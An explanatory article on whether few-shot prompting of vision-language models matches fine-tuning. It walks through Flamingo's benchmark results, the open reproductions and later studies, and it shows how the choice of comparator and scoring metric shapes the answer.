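# Does few-shot prompting of vision-language models match fine-tuning, and how does the choice of benchmark affect the answer?

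## What exactly is compared when prompting is set against fine-tuning?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can answer questions about photographs, write captions and read documents. A general model often needs adapting before it does a particular task well, and two common methods are fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) further on examples of the task, often thousands of them. In few-shot prompting, the user leaves the weights unchanged and puts up to a few dozen solved examples, called demonstrations or shots, in the prompt before the new question.

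Prompting takes much less work than fine-tuning. It needs no training run and few labelled examples, and one copy of the model can serve any number of tasks. It would therefore matter a good deal if prompting were also as accurate. Since 2022 several research groups have reported that it can be, at least on some benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with known answers. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), on a family of DeepMind models, is the best known of these reports. Other groups have found that the examples in a prompt do little more than show the model what form an answer should take. The disagreement is partly about what the models can do and partly a result of the phrase "matches fine-tuning", which has at least four meanings.

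### How a model takes in images and demonstrations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers. To add an image, a vision encoder (a network trained on images) cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting network then converts these lists to the length the language model uses, often merging neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence. The results are called visual tokens, and most current designs put them in the same sequence as the text. The number of visual tokens varies between models. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 turns an image of 336×336 pixels into a 24×24 grid, or 576 visual tokens, while InternVL3.5 starts from 448×448 pixels and merges each 2×2 block of tokens into one, which leaves 256.

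These counts limit how many demonstrations fit, because each one includes its own image. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) points out that eight demonstrations at 576 tokens each exceed the limit of a model that accepts only about 4,000 tokens. Qwen3-VL, a more recent family of openly available models, accepts up to 256,000 tokens according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so a few dozen images now fit.

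The prompt itself is simple. For visual question answering, the task of answering a question about a picture, a prompt with two demonstrations might look like this (the contents are invented, the format is close to Flamingo's):

> Answer with a single word or number.
>
> (photo of a bicycle against a wall) Question: What colour is the bicycle? Answer: red
>
> (photo of cups on a tray) Question: How many cups are there? Answer: 4
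>
> (photo of a dog on a beach) Question: What is the dog carrying? Answer:

The model continues the text after the last "Answer:", and that continuation is its prediction. Flamingo also puts an end marker after each demonstration and cuts off the output where the model generates that marker. When the possible answers form a fixed list, Flamingo instead ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each.

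### The two methods, formally

Zong and colleagues define in-context learning, the formal name for what happens in such a prompt, as estimating

$$p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, I, S)$$

Here $x^*$ is the query (the dog photo and its question), $y^*$ is its answer, and $I$ is the instruction. $S = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)\}$ is the set of demonstrations, with $k = 2$ above, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which stay fixed. Zero-shot prompting omits $S$, so the model estimates $p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, I)$. The difference in accuracy between few-shot and zero-shot prompting is what the demonstrations contribute.

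Fine-tuning uses the same kind of pairs to change $\theta$. Starting from the original weights, the training procedure looks for weights that make the correct answers to $N$ examples as probable as possible. Put as a quantity to minimise, this is the summed negative log-likelihood:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, I, y_{i,<t})$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of one answer. For each token, training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability that the model gives it, based on the image, the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. After training, the model answers from the query and the instruction alone, as in the zero-shot case but with new weights. Fine-tuning processes the examples only during training, whereas a prompted model has to process them again for every query unless it stores the intermediate results.

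In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. For a large model that takes a lot of memory, and each task ends up with its own complete copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual cheaper method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adding a trained correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns (here $k$ is not the number of shots), then $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the user picks. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but with $r = 16$, $B$ and $A$ together have only 131,072, under 1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

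Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on text models. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000. On RoBERTa, a much smaller model, it averaged 87.2 on a standard set of language tasks, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning. Researchers now routinely apply it to vision-language models, so "fine-tuning" in a recent paper may well mean LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. In *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs* (2026), for example, a rank of 16 on a model with 3.8 billion weights meant training 37.2 million of them, or 0.98%.

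### How researchers arrive at a few-shot score

To measure few-shot performance, researchers need two separate sets of labelled items, a support set for demonstrations and a query set for test questions. Zong and colleagues, for example, take the support set from a dataset's training portion and the query set from its test portion. Researchers choose a number of shots, draw that many demonstrations, run the model on the queries and score the answers. Because the score can depend on which demonstrations are drawn, careful researchers repeat the procedure. Zong and colleagues averaged over three random seeds.

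The number of shots can understate how much labelled data a result required. Flamingo's usual prompt contained at most 32 examples, but its support sets held 2,048 for most tasks. A method that retrieves demonstrations similar to the query needs labels for the whole pool. Testing several prompt wordings on labelled items and keeping the best one also uses labels. Even Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompts contained two worked examples with the images removed, which still showed the model what an answer looks like.

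The comparison also needs a scoring method. Accuracy is the share of queries that the model answers correctly. Free-form answers, unlike multiple-choice ones, need a rule for what counts as correct. Exact match requires the same wording as the reference answer, usually after capitals and punctuation are standardized. This can be harsh. In an example from the survey *Visual question answering* (2025), a model that answers "dog" when the reference is "dogs" may get no credit.

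VQA accuracy softens this by using several people's answers. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected ten human answers to each question and scored a model's answer as

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose seven people call a car "red", two "maroon" and one "crimson". A model scores 1 for "red", two thirds for "maroon" and one third for "crimson". It scores 0 for "dark red", because an answer earns credit only if its wording matches one of the ten people's answers.

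With judged match, a second language model decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. Zong and colleagues gave their judge the question, the answer and the reference, and had it reply yes or no. This removes most of the penalty for unusual phrasing but introduces any mistakes the judge makes.

Captions need a different measure, because two good captions of one picture rarely share their exact wording. The most common is CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014). It reduces words to their stems, lists every run of one to four words in the caption, and gives each run a high weight if it is frequent in this caption but rare across the dataset. "Unicycle" therefore counts for much more than "a man". The score is the average cosine similarity between the caption's weights and those of captions that people wrote for the same image. Benchmarks based on COCO, a large collection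 of everyday photographs, use a variant called CIDEr-D, which according to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adds a length penalty and a cap on repeated words to make the score harder to game. CIDEr scores are not percentages and can exceed 100; Flamingo scored 138.1 on COCO after fine-tuning.

All the measures for free-form text except judged match depend on wording. A fine-tuned model has trained on thousands of answers in the dataset's style, while a few-shot model is given only a few and a zero-shot model none. Models that identify what is in an image equally well can therefore get different scores.

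### Four meanings of "matches fine-tuning"

Whether few-shot prompting matches fine-tuning depends on which fine-tuned result it is compared with, and that differs from paper to paper. In a hypothetical case, a benchmark has 20,000 training examples, and a new, large vision-language model scores 71% on it with 16 demonstrations in the prompt.

| Comparator | Its accuracy (invented) | Prompting, at 71% |
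|---|---|---|
| (a) Best published fine-tuned score, from an older and smaller model | 68% | wins by 3 points |
| (b) The same model, fine-tuned on all 20,000 examples | 80% | loses by 9 points |
| (c) The same model, fine-tuned on the same 16 examples | 66% | wins by 5 points |
| (d) A specialist model built for this one task | 83% | loses by 12 points |

The claims that prompting with 16 examples beats the fine-tuned state of the art and that fine-tuning beats prompting by nine points can both be true, because the first uses comparator (a) and the second uses comparator (b).

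In (a), the prompted model differs from the record holder in size, age and training data as well as in method. If the new model had scored 69% with no demonstrations, it would already have beaten the record. The bias can also run the other way, since some record scores come from combining several models or from training directly on the metric. Flamingo's own results include both kinds of comparison. On OKVQA, whose questions call for outside knowledge, it scored 57.8 with 32 demonstrations, against 54.4 for the best published fine-tuned system. On the larger VQAv2, it scored 67.6 with 32 demonstrations and 82.0 after fine-tuning on the full training data. The two results don't contradict each other, because the benchmarks are different, but reading only one of them would give the wrong idea.

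Comparator (b) keeps the model the same and shows how much a large labelled dataset helps, so it suits anyone who already has one. Comparator (c) also keeps the examples the same, which makes it the cleanest comparison of the two methods and the relevant one for a user who has 16 labelled images and can't get more. It is also easy to get wrong, because training on so few examples is sensitive to the setup. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), LoRA's overall score on a set of ten-shot object-detection tasks rose from 12.1 at rank 4 to 14.2 at rank 64, then fell to 13.6 at rank 128. In *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* (2025), LoRA overfitted when there were very few labels, and the results were highly sensitive to any mismatch between training and test prompts. A researcher who tries dozens of prompts but only one LoRA setting will probably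 make prompting look better than it is.

Comparator (d), a specialist model, is the practical comparison for a hospital or a factory. A specialist is usually much smaller than a general model and may have been trained on images that no general model has seen. If a prompted general model loses to a specialist, the result is weak evidence about prompting as a method, but it may settle which system to buy. Comparator (d) can overlap with (a), since a specialist often has the highest score on a narrow benchmark.

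### What "reliably" adds

One win on one benchmark shows that prompting can match fine-tuning. To show that it does so reliably, the result has to hold across tasks, prompt wordings, models and demonstrations. Averages can hide variation between sets of demonstrations. If the 71% above were the mean over many draws of demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly one draw in six would land below 67%, and a user who writes a single prompt gets only one of those draws. Small query sets add more noise. Several tasks in VL-ICL Bench have 200 test items, which at an accuracy near 50% alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, more than the winning margin under (a).

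Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a more thorough protocol in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They tested up to 32 shots on five visual tasks, drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and shot count, balanced the answers within each set where they could, and reported the mean and standard deviation. In the main setting, which used models of about 30 billion weights, sixteen demonstrations improved accuracy in 23 of 25 combinations of task and model family. The effect also depended on model size. On judging which way an object faces, sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-weight Qwen3-VL by 6.7 points but lowered that of the 8-billion-weight version by 3.5. The baseline is zero-shot prompting, so the study is good evidence that demonstrations help across many conditions, but it does not show how they compare with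 fine-tuning. That comparison would need the same range of tasks and models, as well as repeated training runs, because a fine-tuned model's score also varies with its training examples and settings.

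## Where did the claim that a few examples can match fine-tuning come from?

Prompting with solved examples began with text models. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many language tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and researchers at DeepMind wanted a model that could do the same with images and text. Their first system, Frozen, performed far worse than fine-tuned models. A year later, Flamingo beat the best published fine-tuned scores on six benchmarks, and the claim that a few examples can match fine-tuning largely comes from that result.

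### Frozen

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, started with a language model with 7 billion weights and left all of them unchanged ("frozen"). They trained only a vision encoder, on about three million images with captions. The encoder turns an image into two vectors of the same length as the model's word vectors, and training adjusted it so that the language model produced the right caption from those two vectors. Although training used one image at a time, a prompt could contain several images with text between them, which is all that few-shot prompting needs, because the language model processes each image as two more tokens.

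On VQAv2, Frozen scored 29.5% with no demonstrations, 35.7% with one and 38.2% with four. A version also trained on VQAv2 examples reached 48.4%, so four demonstrations closed almost half of the gap between using no examples and training on tens of thousands of them. But Oscar, a system designed for fine-tuning, scored 73.8%. On OKVQA, Frozen with four demonstrations scored 12.6%, less than a third of the 39.4% that a fine-tuned system reached. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues acknowledged that Frozen was often far from the state of the art, and said that they had not aimed for top scores.

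As a control, they also trained a version with every image blacked out, and it still scored 33.3% on VQAv2 with four demonstrations. Going from zero to four demonstrations raised this blind version's score by 7.1 points, compared with 8.7 for the normal version, so most of the benefit of the demonstrations was available without images.

### How Flamingo works

Flamingo keeps Frozen's main idea of leaving the language model unchanged, but at ten times the scale. The largest version has 80 billion weights, of which 70 billion belong to Chinchilla, a DeepMind text model. Alayrac and colleagues trained the vision encoder to give matching images and captions similar vectors, then froze it too. In the final stage, they trained only two new parts that connect the frozen ones.

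The first new part, the Perceiver Resampler, condenses the encoder's output to 64 visual tokens, whatever the size of the image or the length of the video. The second is a set of cross-attention layers, which Alayrac and colleagues inserted between the existing layers of the language model, one before every seventh layer in the largest version. In such a layer, each position in the text computes how relevant each visual token is to it and adds a weighted mix of them to its own representation:

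$$y \leftarrow y + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \text{attention}(y, x)$$

Here $y$ stands for the text representations, $x$ for the visual tokens, and $\alpha$ for a trained number that starts at zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the new layers have no effect at first and the model behaves exactly like Chinchilla. Visual information then enters gradually during training. Each stretch of text attends directly only to the image just before it, and information from earlier images reaches it through the language model's own layers. This makes it easy to add more images, and Flamingo could use 32 demonstrations even though its training sequences contained at most five images.

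The training data came entirely from the web. It included about 2.1 billion images with captions or similar text, 27 million short videos with descriptions, and 43 million web pages with their images left in place among the text. These pages are laid out roughly like a few-shot prompt, with an image, some text about it, another image and so on. Alayrac and colleagues considered them essential to few-shot learning, and tested this by retraining a 3-billion-weight version of the model without them.

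The test used four demonstrations on five benchmarks. Alayrac and colleagues calculated an overall score by dividing each result by the best fine-tuned score on that benchmark and averaging the percentages. Removing the web pages cut this score from 70.7 to 53.4, while removing the captioned images cut it only to 60.9. Most of the loss from removing the web pages was in captioning. The COCO score fell from 86.5 to 54.1, while the VQAv2 score fell only from 55.8 to 52.7. With results only at four demonstrations, it is hard to tell whether the web pages taught the model to use demonstrations or simply made it better at describing images.

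Freezing the language model also helped. When Alayrac and colleagues trained its weights along with the new layers, the overall score dropped to 62.7, which they attributed to the model losing abilities it had learned from text. Frozen, an earlier model, had also scored lower on VQAv2 when its language model was trained.

### Six records out of fifteen

Alayrac and colleagues tested Flamingo on 16 benchmarks, 15 of which had a published fine-tuned score to compare with. The table orders these 15 by the number of examples used to train the best fine-tuned model. An asterisk marks the five benchmarks used to make design decisions during development. Captioning benchmarks are scored with CIDEr and most of the others with some form of accuracy, so the sizes of the gaps between Flamingo and the fine-tuned models are hard to compare across rows.

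| Benchmark | Task | Record holder's training examples | Fine-tuned record | Flamingo-80B, 32 shots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO* | Captions for photos | 500,000 | 143.3 | 113.8 | −29.5 |
| VATEX* | Captions for videos | 500,000 | 76.3 | 65.1 | −11.2 |
| VQAv2* | Questions about photos | 444,000 | 80.2 | 67.6 | −12.6 |
| MSRVTTQA | Questions about videos | 130,000 | 46.8 | 31.0 | −15.8 |
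| VisDial | Dialogue about a photo | 123,000 | 75.2 | 55.6 | −19.6 |
| STAR | Multiple-choice questions about videos | 46,000 | 36.7 | 42.2 | +5.5 |
| NextQA | Questions about cause and time in videos | 38,000 | 25.2 | 33.5 | +8.3 |
| Flickr30K | Captions for photos | 30,000 | 67.4 | 75.4 | +8.0 |
| MSVDQA* | Questions about videos | 27,000 | 47.9 | 52.3 | +4.4 |
| VizWiz | Questions about blind people's photos | 20,000 | 57.2 | 49.8 | −7.4 |
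| TextVQA | Questions about text in photos | 20,000 | 54.7 | 37.9 | −16.8 |
| OKVQA* | Questions needing outside knowledge | 10,000 | 54.4 | 57.8 | +3.4 |
| YouCook2 | Captions for cooking videos | 10,000 | 138.7 | 86.8 | −51.9 |
| HatefulMemes | Detecting hateful memes | 9,000 | 79.1 | 70.0 | −9.1 |
| iVQA | Questions about videos | 6,000 | 35.4 | 45.3 | +9.9 |

Flamingo beat six of the 15 records. Alayrac and colleagues report six in their text, and the scores in their results table support that count, but the table's caption gives seven.

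The abstract states the result more strongly, saying that Flamingo outperforms models "fine-tuned on thousands of times more task-specific data" on numerous benchmarks. On the six benchmarks where Flamingo won, the previous record holders had used about 190 to 1,400 times as many examples as the 32 in Flamingo's prompt. The public announcement, *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), was more careful. It said that Flamingo won in "several cases" against models that used "multiple orders of magnitude" more data, and suggested that people without expertise would be able to adapt such models to new tasks quickly.

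The amount of training data partly explains which records Flamingo beat. Flamingo lost all five comparisons in which the record holder had trained on more than 100,000 examples, and won six of the ten in which it had trained on fewer than 50,000. This makes sense if fine-tuning keeps improving with more data while a prompt stays at 32 examples. But the amount of data doesn't explain the result on YouCook2, where the record holder had trained on only 10,000 examples and Flamingo reached just 63% of the record, its worst relative result.

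Flamingo's results also seem to depend on how hard the records were to beat. On STAR, NextQA and iVQA, Flamingo beat the record even with its zero-shot prompt, which contains two examples without their images. All three records came from the papers that had introduced the benchmarks, so other groups had probably made little effort to improve on them. The 3-billion-weight Flamingo, with 32 demonstrations, also beat these three records and the one on Flickr30K. The records on OKVQA and MSVDQA were the only ones that Flamingo needed both its largest model and demonstrations with images to beat.

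Those two are also the only wins on benchmarks used in development. Alayrac and colleagues warn that scores on these benchmarks may be too favourable, because they chose the model's design partly by its performance there. They made no design decisions on the benchmarks for the other four wins, but a much smaller model could also beat the previous records on those. The six wins are therefore weaker evidence for few-shot learning than the headline suggests.

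### What fine-tuning did for Flamingo itself

Alayrac and colleagues also fine-tuned the 80-billion-parameter model on each of the nine tasks where prompting had fallen short of the record. Fine-tuning improved its scores on all nine and set new records on five: VQAv2 (from 67.6 to 82.0), HatefulMemes (70.0 to 86.6), VizWiz (49.8 to 65.7), MSRVTTQA (31.0 to 47.4) and VATEX. The smallest gain was on VisDial, where the validation score rose from 56.8 to 61.8.

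Part of the gain from fine-tuning may have come from changes to the setup rather than from the labelled examples. During fine-tuning, Alayrac and colleagues raised the image resolution from 320 to 480 pixels a side and trained the vision encoder, while keeping the language model frozen. Sharper images probably helped raise the score on TextVQA from 36.0 to 57.1, because the model has to read small print in that benchmark. The researchers also searched for the best training settings on each task, whereas they used nearly the same settings for every task when prompting. Even so, the gains of 14 to 17 points on VQAv2, VizWiz, MSRVTTQA and HatefulMemes are hard to explain by resolution alone.

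They did not fine-tune Flamingo on the six tasks where prompting had beaten other fine-tuned models. The paper therefore has no case in which prompting matched fine-tuning of the same model. Fine-tuning helped on every task where they tried it, so it would probably have helped on those six as well.

Flamingo compared less favourably with fine-tuned models on image classification, which Alayrac and colleagues reported separately from the 16 benchmarks. In ImageNet, a model must assign each photo to one of 1,000 categories, far more than a prompt of 16 examples can cover. With 16 random examples, Flamingo-80B classified 66.4% of photos correctly. Choosing the 16 examples most similar to the photo being classified from a pool of 5,000 raised this to 76.0%, and also averaging over several orderings of the examples gave 77.3%, the best few-shot result. The best fine-tuned model at the time scored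 90.9%.

More surprisingly, Flamingo's own vision encoder scored 77.9% with no labelled examples, by picking the category name whose vector best matched the photo's. Adding a 70-billion-weight language model and 5,000 labelled images made the result slightly worse. On Kinetics700, a set of videos of human actions, few-shot Flamingo scored slightly higher than its encoder (64.2% against 62.9%), but again far below the fine-tuned record of 89.0%. Alayrac and colleagues suggested that learning to match images to texts, as the encoder did, is closer to classification than learning to generate text is.

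Alayrac and colleagues named several other limits. Performance levelled off quickly beyond 32 demonstrations, whereas fine-tuning usually keeps improving with more data. Each added demonstration increases the compute needed for every answer. Long demonstrations may not fit, since 32 VisDial dialogues take up at least 4,096 tokens and Chinchilla had been trained on sequences of 2,048. The order and format of the demonstrations can also change the results considerably. The researchers therefore recommended prompting when there are about 32 labelled examples or fewer, and wrote that no single few-shot method would suit every situation.

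They also raised a more basic doubt, because studies of text models had suggested that examples mostly help a model identify a task it can already do ("task location"). That would explain why a few examples help a lot and further ones add little, and it fits Flamingo's respectable scores when the examples in the prompt had no images.

### The open reproductions

DeepMind did not release Flamingo's weights or training data, so other researchers could not check the results directly. Two groups built their own versions in 2023. For *OpenFlamingo*, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on public data, using Flamingo's design. Across seven image benchmarks, these models averaged 80 to 89% of the performance of similarly sized Flamingo models.

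OpenFlamingo fell short of Flamingo mostly because it gained less from demonstrations. With no demonstrations, its 9-billion-parameter version scored 52.7 on VQAv2, slightly above Flamingo-9B's 51.8. With 32, OpenFlamingo-9B gained 0.6 points, reaching 53.3, while Flamingo-9B gained 8.6, reaching 60.4. Gao and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause, because a typical sequence of text and images contained only two images. They also reported that, with 32 demonstrations similar to the query, OpenFlamingo-9B averaged 62% of the best fine-tuned scores as of June 2023 and Flamingo-9B averaged 72%.

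The AI company Hugging Face built IDEFICS, whose larger version has 80 billion weights, as many as Flamingo. Hugging Face trained it mainly on a public collection of 141 million web documents. According to *OBELICS* (2023), the paper on that collection, IDEFICS with 32 demonstrations equalled or beat Flamingo on four of eight benchmarks: COCO, Flickr30K, OKVQA and VizWiz. However, the COCO scores are not comparable, according to Hugging Face's *IDEFICS* page, because IDEFICS's training data included COCO.

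IDEFICS did not train on videos, so only two of Flamingo's six wins could be checked, and it reproduced both. It scored 81.1 on Flickr30K, where the 2022 record was 67.4, and 57.8 on OKVQA, the same as Flamingo. The OKVQA result is less independent than it looks, because that benchmark's photos come from COCO. Still, a second group using different data and a different language model got few-shot scores above the same fine-tuned records, so Flamingo's wins on these benchmarks are unlikely to be a fluke or an error at DeepMind.

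IDEFICS, the reproduction of Flamingo, did not reproduce its gains on HatefulMemes, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect score is 100. Flamingo rose from 46.4 with its zero-shot prompt to 70.0 with 32 demonstrations, while IDEFICS fell from 60.6 to 52.5. The two models are the same size and have nearly the same design, so a result like Flamingo's may not carry over to other models.

### What became of the records

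Fine-tuned models soon retook at least two of the six records. The OKVQA record was beaten within five months. *PaLI* (2022), which describes a Google model with 17 billion weights, listed Flamingo's 32-shot score of 57.8 alongside fine-tuned results, and PaLI's own fine-tuned score was 64.5. The next version, with 55 billion weights, scored 66.1. Flamingo's few-shot record on NextQA lasted longer. According to *PaLI-X* (2023), the paper on that larger model, it was still the record thirteen months after publication, when PaLI-X scored 38.3 against Flamingo's 33.5. A footnote in the paper says that nobody knows what a fine-tuned Flamingo would have scored on NextQA.

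PaLI-X performed much better when fine-tuned than when prompted. After extra training on few-shot prompts, it scored 57.1 on VQAv2 with 32 demonstrations, about ten points below Flamingo. When fine-tuned on the task, it scored 86.0, four points above the fine-tuned Flamingo. Its developers thought they might have weakened its few-shot ability by training the language part of the model, which DeepMind had frozen in Flamingo. If so, the best model for prompting may not be the best one for fine-tuning, and a comparison between the methods depends on which model a researcher picks.

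Researchers compared other few-shot methods with Flamingo using its scores on MSVDQA. *Language Models with Image Descriptors are Strong Few-Shot Video-Language Learners* (2022) describes one such method, which needed no training on video. It turned each video into a written description and gave that to a text model. With five examples it scored 39.1, not far below the 41.7 that Flamingo-80B reached with four. Evidently, a text model with adequate descriptions could achieve much of Flamingo's few-shot performance on this benchmark.

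Flamingo did worse on a new benchmark from DeepMind, *Perception Test* (Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues, 2023). About 100 people filmed short scenes designed to test skills such as memory and physical understanding, for example by hiding an object under one of several cups for the viewer to follow. With eight demonstrations, Flamingo-80B answered 45.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, less than the 51.0% scored by a baseline that ignored the video and chose the most frequent answer among eight examples. A fine-tuned model called SeViLA scored 62.0%, and people scored 91.4%.

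Meanwhile, developers began to present their models differently. Alongside IDEFICS, Hugging Face released versions with further training on instructions and conversations, and recommended trying those first. The larger of these scored 37.4 on VQAv2 with the zero-shot prompt and 67.5 with four demonstrations. The demonstrations probably taught it to give the short answers that VQAv2 rewards, since four examples can hardly have taught it that much about images. In 2024 the company followed up with a model a tenth the size, which Hugging Face's *Introducing Idefics2* (2024) promoted mainly on question answering and on reading text in images. According to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face introduces Idefics2, an 8B open source visual language model*, the company also dropped Flamingo's gated cross-attention and put visual tokens in the same sequence as the text.

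*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, gives few-shot scores for video captioning but zero-shot scores for video question answering. It presents Gemini Ultra's 29.9 on NextQA as the zero-shot state of the art, ahead of Flamingo's 26.7. That score was still below the 33.5 that Flamingo had reached with 32 demonstrations the year before, and well below the score of the fine-tuned PaLI-X.

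General models have since improved at captioning without fine-tuning on each benchmark. Flamingo's worst result relative to the record was on YouCook2. Gemini Ultra later scored 135.4 there with a few-shot prompt, close to the fine-tuned record of 138.7 from 2022, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a score of 188.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On VATEX, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.3, below both the 2022 record of 76.3 and the 84.2 that Flamingo achieved after fine-tuning. These comparisons are approximate because both benchmarks use YouTube videos, some of which disappear over time.

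## Which does better when one model gets both treatments?

The clearest test of prompting against fine-tuning applies both to one vision-language model on one task, preferably with the same examples. When the two sides use different models, the result mixes two effects. Suppose researchers prompt a new model A, which scores $P_A$, and compare it with an older model B, which scores $F_B$ after fine-tuning. If $F_A$ is the score that A would reach after fine-tuning, then

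$$P_A - F_B = (P_A - F_A) + (F_A - F_B)$$

The first bracket is the difference between the methods, and the second is the difference between the models. In the invented benchmark described earlier, the new model with few-shot prompting beats the older record by 3 points. It scores 9 points lower than it would with fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned new model scores 12 points higher than the fine-tuned old one. Testing one model both ways removes the second bracket and leaves only the difference between the methods.

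Other differences can still distort the comparison. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, set three conditions for a fair test on text models: a precisely defined task, equal resources, and a measure that works for both methods. They criticise many earlier studies for giving the methods unequal resources, for example by fine-tuning for a single pass over the data or by using models of different sizes. They instead search over the settings of each method and compare the best results. Computation is harder to equalise, because the two methods use it at different stages.

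For vision-language models, both methods should also use the same image resolution and scoring rule. Flamingo's developers, for instance, used a higher resolution for fine-tuning. "The same examples" can also be ambiguous, because a researcher may fine-tune on all 1,000 examples and draw demonstrations from the same set, but fit only 32 in each prompt.

### Precedents from text models

Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can work well. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T0, a text model with 11 billion weights, on 20 to 70 examples per task by training small vectors that rescale its internal values. It scored 72.4% on nine datasets, compared with 66.6% for a prompted GPT-3 that was 16 times as large. But T0 had scored 66.9% with no examples, so much of its success came from the base model.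 In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by testing both methods on the same OPT models, in seven sizes, with the same number of examples. With 16 examples, the methods did about equally well on test items similar to the examples. On items designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, fine-tuning led by 8 to 12 points for the models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights, but had no clear lead for the largest, with 30 billion.

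The two methods also generalise differently. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about fictional celebrities, either by fine-tuning or by putting the whole dataset in the prompt. They gave each fact in one direction ("name is the director of this film") and tested the other ("the director of this film is..."). The prompted model got nearly all of the questions right. The fine-tuned model got almost none right, because it always chose names that had been answers during training. When the researchers had a model draw inferences from the data in its prompt and added them to the training set, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting. Ghosh and colleagues, using invented grammars, found that fine-tuning beat prompting on new strings from the training language but not on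 other languages. Most vision benchmarks draw their training and test items from one source, which probably favours fine-tuning.

### A large gap on visual entailment

*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 11 billion weights, under all three conditions. In visual entailment, the model must decide whether a photo supports a sentence (entailment), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). For a photo of a woman holding a stick, "A woman carrying a stick" is an entailment.

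The test set has 14,740 labelled pairs. Ranges in the table cover two prompts that list the three labels in different orders.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "contradiction", the most common label | 38.8% |
| Zero-shot, with every photo replaced by a black image | 36.0–36.9% |
| Zero-shot | 41.3–44.5% |
| Three demonstrations, best of six arrangements | 48.7% |
| Six demonstrations | 35.0–36.5% |
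| Fine-tuned | 83.3% |

Three demonstrations, one for each label, helped a little, though part of that gain comes from reporting the best of six arrangements. With six demonstrations, the model did worse than if it had always answered "contradiction", because it chose "neutral" for 70 to 80% of the pairs when only about 26% are neutral. Pitta and colleagues fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at lower precision. The fine-tuned model reached 83.3%, slightly above the previous best system's 80.9%.

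The 35-point gap between fine-tuning and the best prompt is probably too large for a better choice of demonstrations to close. But the comparison is lopsided, because the training set contains 401,717 labelled pairs and the prompts contained at most six. It shows how much a large dataset adds, but not which method makes better use of a few examples. Pitta and colleagues ran each experiment once and tried only one arrangement of the six demonstrations. They scored the label the model wrote out, and note that ranking the three labels by probability might have given different results.

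### From one thousand examples to eight thousand

The amount of training data can reverse the result. In *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and LoRA on two Hugging Face models, the smaller IDEFICS (9 billion weights) and its successor, Idefics2 (8 billion). They put 32 random demonstrations in the prompt for IDEFICS and 8 for Idefics2, whose images take up more tokens. They trained LoRA on 1,000 examples and, in a further experiment, on 8,000. The COCO scores are CIDEr and the others are accuracy.

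| Model and benchmark | Zero-shot | Prompted | LoRA, 1,000 examples | LoRA, 8,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS, VQAv2 | 29.3 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| IDEFICS, OKVQA | 30.5 | 48.5 | 47.1 | 53.2 |
| IDEFICS, COCO | 63.1 | 105.9 | 97.8 | 110.4 |
| Idefics2, VQAv2 | 55.4 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| Idefics2, OKVQA | 43.1 | 57.7 | 55.1 | 64.3 |
| Idefics2, COCO | 40.0 | 122.5 | 116.7 | 133.8 |

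Few-shot prompting beat LoRA fine-tuning in five of six comparisons when LoRA was trained on 1,000 examples, but lost all six when it was trained on 8,000. For Idefics2, the extra 7,000 examples raised LoRA's accuracy by about nine points on both question-answering benchmarks.

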